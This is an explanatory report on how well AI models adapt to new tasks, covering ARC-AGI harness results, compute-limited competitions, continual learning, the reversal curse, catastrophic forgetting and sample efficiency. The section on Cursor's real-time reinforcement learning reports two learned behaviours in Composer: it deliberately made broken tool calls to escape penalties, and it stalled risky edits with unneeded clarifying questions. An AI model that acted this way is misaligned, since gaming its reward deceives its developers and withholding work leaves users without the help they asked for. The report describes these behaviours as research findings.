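1. The model decides what the coloured cells represent, such as a player, a wall or a switch, and which of their properties to keep track of.
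2. It writes a program that predicts how each move will change them.
3. It checks the program against every move so far and corrects it where the prediction is wrong.
4. It plans a sequence of moves inside the program, where mistakes cost nothing.
5. It makes those moves in the real game, and returns to the program if something unexpected happens.

Suppose the program contains the rule "pressing the right key moves the blue square one cell to the right". If the square stays put next to a grey cell, the program's prediction was wrong, and the model might add a rule that grey cells block movement. It can then find a route around them without using any moves.

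Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99 percent using Schema, with help from the stronger Claude Fable 5 on difficult games. These scores are somewhat inflated. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using Fable 5 or, for Sol, more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and harness developers can practise on them. But a second try can hardly explain an increase from 13 to 95 percent.

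Neither harness changed the model's weights. If a harness also contains no information about a particular game, the model can learn about that game only by playing it and using its existing weights to interpret what happens. The same model must therefore have had the ability to learn the games, in some form, when it scored 13 percent. That score partly measured how well the model coped with losing its memory, so some of the apparent leap in adaptation between July and September 2026 came from better testing.

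Schema's own contribution is harder to judge. Besides preserving the model's memory, it gives the model a method, which is to write a theory, test it and plan with it. Choosing a good method is part of adapting to something new, so some of the ability shown with Schema belongs to the people who designed the harness. Later models needed less of this help, since GPT-6 Astra wrote and tested its own programs to model the games when it could run code. Developers may have trained the model to follow the kind of method that harnesses had supplied earlier.

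Other results point the same way but are weaker evidence. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 percent. The 30 percent matches the model's official score on the hidden games, so the two figures probably come from different games. On ARC-AGI-2, a harness by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent in late 2025, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Some of that gain must come from the extra computation rather than from better use of the same amount.

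### Large models on small computers

The ARC competitions provide different evidence about scale because they limit the computing power an entry may use. In 2026, a version 2 entry ran on four graphics cards with no internet connection and had twelve hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that these limits allowed Qwen3.8-27B about 62,000 tokens for each grid it had to produce.

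Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85 percent on version 2.

Frieder's system scored 87.2 percent on version 2's public leaderboard and 75.6 percent on version 3's. It runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open mixture-of-experts model that Frieder says has 176 billion parameters. (Nguyen and Trinh give 125 billion, with 6 billion active for each token.) At 16 bits each, 176 billion parameters would take up 352 gigabytes, but the four graphics cards hold only 96. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the rest at three bits per parameter and trained the smaller model to make up for the lost precision. On version 2, several copies of the model independently write programs that transform the grids, and a further step checks and corrects their solutions. One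 of the two final submissions for each competition also used weights from reinforcement learning.

Nguyen and Trinh used the same pretrained model under the same limits and scored 56.7 percent. Pretraining can't explain a 30-point difference between two systems that share it. Frieder attributes the high score to many complementary choices in design and training.

The pretrained model still matters, as the range of version 2 scores suggests:

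| System | What it started from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Nothing | 4% |
| TRM | Training on grid puzzles only | 8% |
| NVARC model with further training | Pretrained model, 4 billion parameters | 33% |
| 76-million-parameter network | Training from scratch | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Nguyen and Trinh | Pretrained model, 27 billion parameters | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Nguyen and Trinh | Larger pretrained mixture of experts | 57% |
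| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Frieder | The same model | 87% |

The systems did not all face the same puzzles, and they differ in much more than size. The network trained from scratch even did slightly better than a pretrained one with about 50 times as many parameters, although a larger model may have helped by writing some of its practice puzzles. But the systems that write and correct programs depend on a model that has learned to program from an enormous amount of code, so Frieder's method would not work with TRM.

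The developers of the game-playing entries drew a similar lesson. According to ARC Prize, the three leading ARC-AGI-3 entries of June 2026 ran on open models with 27 or 31 billion parameters. Tufa Labs, which came first, attributed its progress to better underlying models and to letting the model see pictures of the board, and found that hand-made tools worsened the results. The third-placed entry could generate several possible moves and choose between them, but its best run had those features switched off. These results seem to conflict with the large gains from Schema, though Schema used much stronger models and mostly gave them a way of working, not ready-made tools.

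### Pretraining as raw material

Many of these results fit an interaction view, in which pretraining gives models knowledge and partial skills, and longer reasoning and reinforcement learning turn these into the ability to handle something new. Patel's optimistic friends held roughly this view in 2024. It would explain why scaling pretraining did little to raise ARC scores, and why the scores rose so quickly once reasoning models arrived.

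If the view is right, asking what share of the gains came from scale has no single answer. Suppose researchers tested four models on unfamiliar tasks and got these scores:

| | Without later training | With later training |
|---|---|---|
| Small pretrained model | 5% | 10% |
| Large pretrained model | 10% | 60% |

Scale adds 5 points without later training and 50 with it. Later training likewise adds 5 points to the small model and 50 to the large one. Of the total gain of 55 points, scale and later training each produce only 5 alone, and the other 45 require both. Someone could therefore conclude that scale hardly matters or that it matters more than anything else, depending on whether they compared only the models without later training or only those with it.

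Yue and colleagues provide some of the best support for this view, because if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing solutions, the base model must already have them. Distillation also supports it, since small reasoning models have often learned their skill from large ones. In mixture-of-experts experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, reinforcement learning did not remove the differences in mathematical performance that pretraining had left. This is close to the comparison needed, but it measured school mathematics rather than adaptation.

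None of this establishes the pattern in the table, where the large model gains far more from the same later training. The results would also make sense if scale and later training each added a fixed amount, or if the quality of the pretraining data mattered and not the quantity. Ordinary comparisons of scores can settle little. For example, ARC Prize reports that two models in the same family, Inkling 2 Mini and Inkling 2 Small, scored 49.3 and 81.7 percent on version 2 in November 2026. Size may account for the gap, but ARC Prize's list doesn't show whether their developer trained them in the same way.

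### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could settle much of this by pretraining a series of models that differed only in scale, then giving them all the same later training and harness. They would need to test each model as a base model with a few examples, after reinforcement learning, with longer reasoning, and finally in a harness that saved the model's notes. A lead for the larger models that grew from stage to stage would support the interaction view. A constant lead would mean that scale and later training contribute separately. If the larger models had no lead at any stage, the strong claim would be right.

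The tasks would have to be new, meaning written after the models' training had finished. They should range from easy to very hard, and the prompt should supply any facts they require. Researchers should record whether each model succeeded and how many examples or moves it needed.

"The same later training" could mean the same number of attempts during reinforcement learning, in which case larger models use more computation, or the same amount of computation, in which case smaller models get more practice. The same choice arises with test-time compute, and the fair comparison depends on whether one cares about learning from little experience or about using little computation. As the technology site Noqta points out, no harness is neutral either, because every decision about memory or tools favours some models over others, so it would be safer to use several.

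The researchers would also need to repeat each run. When Nguyen and Trinh reran identical versions of their smallest model, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. With five runs per model, a difference of less than about 2.4 points between two models' averages could easily be due to chance.

Small versions of this experiment are affordable, but they might miss an interaction that appears only in large models. Only a few companies could pay to run it at the size of the leading models of 2026, and they have little commercial reason to put a weak small model through the full training they give their best one.

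## Can models turn new experience into lasting skill, and how much data do they need?

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game by playing it, but afterwards it keeps only its notes. A person who finishes a game remembers it the next day and may play other games better as a result.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means learning from experience throughout a system's working life without losing earlier skills. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that the lack of it was the main reason companies could not use models as they use employees. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at this, but was more bothered that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, without anyone having to design a training course for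 them.

Patel compared users, who could rewrite a model's prompt but not change the model, to a saxophone teacher who can only pass on written notes. The teacher sends a student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will learn to play this way, however good the notes become. Models did pick up Patel's preferences during a session, and after he had rewritten a bad paragraph, their suggestions for the next one were often good. But none of this carried over to the next session.

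Patel's objection to solving this with a longer context or a file of notes is that summaries lose too much. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. The ARC-AGI-3 results support his objection but also suggest a remedy, since Astra did far better when the harness preserved its reasoning than when it had only its notes. The saxophone is also a hard case for written notes, because playing one depends on muscle control that nobody can put into words, whereas much office work already relies on written instructions and handover notes.

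In a reply to the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, expected developers to retrain models on data from their own work every week, and eventually every day. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032. In another reply, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought people learn at work largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each update, but that these were shrinking differences of degree. He also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would have fixed Patel's podcast tools.

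*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces a further argument from Patel. Developers were paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that this practice was pointless if models would soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI was not close if they wouldn't. But teaching a skill in advance could still make sense even if every copy of a model could learn it alone, because the developer pays once and millions of copies can then use the skill. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

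### What fine-tuning does to a new fact

A developer can make new information last by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The model may then repeat the information without being able to use it.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Some facts put the name first and others put the description first. Each appeared in 30 different wordings, but always in the same order. The researchers then asked questions in both orders. The largest model answered this share correctly:

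| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that had learned that Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* could not name her when asked who directed it. It gave her name no higher probability than a random name. Smaller GPT-3 models failed in the same way, so using a larger model did not help.

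The failure makes sense given how training works. Fine-tuning on the sentence about Barrington makes the film more probable after her name. It doesn't train the model to predict her name after the film, so the weights that would produce that answer may hardly change. The models were able to make the inference, since they had no trouble reversing a statement when it was in the prompt, but training on a fact did not make them do so.

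Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know how often each order had appeared in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to discuss private individuals.

Other training methods reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained with a different objective, scored about 80 percent on one reversal test, while Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversals. The failure therefore comes largely from the usual way of training,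 not from a limit on what a neural network can store.

### The same facts in the prompt

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material in its prompt and through fine-tuning. When tested on reversed versions of the statements about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the model got nearly all of them right with the material in its prompt and almost none after fine-tuning.

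The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. One gave the model nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked whether glon were more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting still worked better there. Another test used a large set of connected facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, with made-up words replacing the real ones. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the set pointed to the same answers. When the material gave only one fact about a category, the model struggled with every inference from it, and putting the material in the prompt hardly helped.

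Lampinen and colleagues also combined the two methods. They had a model read the material in its prompt, rephrase it, reverse its statements and draw conclusions from it, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often worked better than putting the original material in the prompt. This suggests that a model's ability to learn from its prompt can help it build lasting knowledge, though this takes extra computation.

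### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on something new can also damage what it already knows, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose a tiny network has two weights and predicts

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a linear model with weights 2 and 0 has learned that the input (1, 0) should give 2, and now has to learn that (1, 1) should give 4. Gradient descent on the new example raises both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops when they reach 3 and 1. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 3. Weights of 2 and 2 would have got both right, but training on the new example alone doesn't produce them. Replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones, would have produced them. Developers often can't use replay because they no longer have the original data or never had it.

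In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting one fact at a time. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on 20 invented facts in sequence. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required using the facts, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

After learning 20 facts, the model could answer only 1 percent of the questions about earlier facts when the training data for each fact was one statement in two formats. It could answer 46 percent when the data for each fact contained 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues separately changed the training data for an early fact and for the ten facts that followed it. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the early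 fact by about 38 points, while using them for the early fact made no clear difference. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on how narrow the later training is than on how well the model learned the fact.

The forgotten facts had not vanished. When the model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact, it typically kept 69 percent of the probability that training had added to a statement of that fact. But even the better method lost over half the answers after only 20 facts. With the relevant fact in its prompt, the original model answered about 90 percent of questions, although by a more lenient standard.

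*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that when a model trains on new text, forgetting is concentrated in the output weights for tokens that rarely occur in that text. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of these weights, which the model compares with its internal state to choose the next token. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's adjustment by the typical size of its recent gradients, so even weights with tiny gradients can change a lot. Raising a constant in that calculation, for the output weights only, removed between 39 and 68 percent of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters, without making them worse at learning the new material. This change can help only where the new text leaves much of the vocabulary unused.

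Larger models may not be better at turning new experience into lasting skill. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which forgetting got worse as language models grew. Larger models don't necessarily retain less in total, though, since a model that starts with more skill has more to lose.

### Changing the weights during use

The largest deployment described here comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how the company updates its Composer model from the reactions of its users. The tutorial site Daily Dose of DS dates the method's announcement to March 2026. Each cycle takes about five hours:

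1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model.
2. It turns users' reactions into rewards. Keeping the model's edit counts in its favour, for example, and an annoyed reply counts against it.
3. It uses reinforcement learning to adjust all the weights.
4. It tests the new model for lost abilities, and releases it if the results are good.

In the company's own comparison, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. These gains are small, but they show that a developer can keep updating a widely used model without severely degrading its performance.

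The method also produced unwanted behavior. At one stage, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and continued to do so until Cursor changed the reward.

This is close to the periodic retraining that Kokotajlo described, but Patel wanted a model that learns like his editor, who picks up one employer's taste from a few remarks. Composer needs an enormous number of interactions to become slightly better for the average user, and Cursor was still exploring versions for particular organisations.

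Keeping weights fixed also has a practical advantage. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is the loss of certification, rather than the computing time. Safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals apply to one exact set of weights, so any change puts them in doubt. Saved notes avoid this problem because they leave the weights unchanged.

Whether notes are enough depends on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that edit the prompt, compress the context or update the weights. It tested them as new subjects arrived, facts went out of date and agents built up experience. No method suited every kind of change. Reinforcement learning during use worked best when facts changed, although unreliable rewards easily disrupted it.

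### Larger models need less text

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer examples to reach a given level of performance. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that larger models reach a given loss after training on fewer tokens than smaller ones.

The scaling law introduced at the start implies the same thing, and also a limit. The removable loss is A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ, where p is the number of parameters and d the amount of data. Suppose both exponents are 0.3, so that multiplying parameters or data by ten halves the corresponding term. A developer wants a removable loss of 0.4:

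| Model | Parameter term | Data term needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 billion tokens |
| Ten times as large | 0.15 | 0.25 | About 5 billion |
| Infinitely large | 0 | 0.40 | 1 billion |

Making the model ten times as large cuts the data it needs by about 95 percent. Any further increase in size can cut it by at most another factor of five. The saving also depends on the target loss. For an easy target, a removable loss of 1.3, the larger model would still need more than 60 percent as much data as the smaller one.

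Kaplan and colleagues' finding is evidence against the strong claim if learning faster from pretraining text counts as adaptation. The evidence is only indirect, because a model can also lower its loss sooner by storing facts after fewer repetitions. In Song and Ye's small networks, increasing size sped up memorisation more than generalisation.

A model's data efficiency in pretraining can also differ from its efficiency on a new task afterwards. It might need trillions of tokens of pretraining and then learn a new labelling rule from a dozen examples. Conversely, in the experiments by Singh and colleagues, networks gradually lost their ability to learn from context while their training loss was still falling.

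### How much language does a child hear?

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) collects three estimates of how many words children hear by age five, ranging from 6 million to 60 million. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts children's early exposure at roughly 10 million to 100 million words, compared with 1 trillion to 10 trillion for many current models, so these models get between ten thousand and a million times as many words.

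Children also speed up. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used checklists on which parents had marked the words their children said. The data covered 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to

(age)^κ

If κ is 1, each hour of listening contributes as much as the last, and a child's odds of saying the word rise by 10 percent between 20 and 22 months. Frank's estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 over the same two months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

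Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children. Their values of κ stayed around 1, so their learning didn't accelerate.

The children's learning may speed up partly because their memory, processing speed and control of their mouths improve as they grow. Frank suggests that they also learn how to learn, by using the words and grammar they know to work out the meaning of new ones. A large language model does something similar when it infers the meaning of a made-up word from context. Frank's small models were probably trained on too little text to develop that ability, so the experiment shows that models learn inefficiently at first but doesn't show how well the largest ones learn after pretraining.

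The gap also varies with what the model has to learn. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard. As the data grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on word meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. Children can look at a dog while someone says "dog", but these models had only the transcripts.

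### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Defenders of language models often reply that children don't start from nothing, because evolution has in effect trained them for hundreds of millions of years. They argue that pretraining should therefore be compared with evolution and childhood combined.

However, evolution can't have passed on much information, so what children inherit is not equivalent to having read trillions of words. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Only part of that concerns the brain. By the estimate of Morris and colleagues, a language model with 8 billion parameters can memorise nearly five times as much as the whole genome holds.

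A good learning procedure and some basic expectations about objects and people could each take up far less space. So evolution may have made children better learners without giving them much knowledge. But if so, Sutskever is right that people have a better learning algorithm.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Branwen doubts several explanations for why people need less data than language models. He argues that the human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain, and that none of the learning rules proposed for biological neurons works better than the one artificial networks use. He also doubts that children make up the difference through their senses, because most of what they see and hear is repetitive, and people who are blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence. Children don't seem to choose their experiences especially well either, since they will watch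 the same video hundreds of times. Branwen offers his own explanation, which he presents as speculative.

Branwen also points out that the gap nearly disappears in some narrow comparisons, such as learning from examples in a prompt. If pretraining stands in for evolution and childhood, these comparisons are fairer, because they begin when the model already has its background knowledge.

### Choosing experiments

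*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with professional researchers on eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each participant, human or model, could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. Participants proposed experiments, and the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for all of them. They then read the results and decided what to try next.

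Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a participant's experiments needed to reach a given score. If an expert's experiments took 40 hours and a model's took 20 to reach the same score, the model was twice as efficient. They recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem, and used the best attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differed so much between problems.

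This measures how well a model adapts within a single project by choosing an informative experiment, learning from the result and changing course. Newer models seem to keep learning from results for longer. Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution in the last ten hours of computing time in 43 percent of its runs, compared with 21 percent for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often settled on their first workable solution and only adjusted its settings.

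But a researcher who can already predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, so stored knowledge also saves computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by asking models to predict the scores of experiments from their descriptions. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of simply guessing that the next score would equal the last one and the highest that random variation allowed. Some of Opus 5.5's efficiency may therefore reflect how much it knows about machine learning rather than how quickly it learns. The efficiency score also leaves out the computation the model uses to think.

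The models still had weaknesses as experimenters. The strongest human participants first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, although none of the human submissions did either.

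Having a clear score also helped the models. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and gave the models no feedback on their submissions. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with scores throughout, so the comparison understates how the model would do against people facing the same uncertainty. The models built their own tests in almost every run without scores. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested its work on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real scores poorly.
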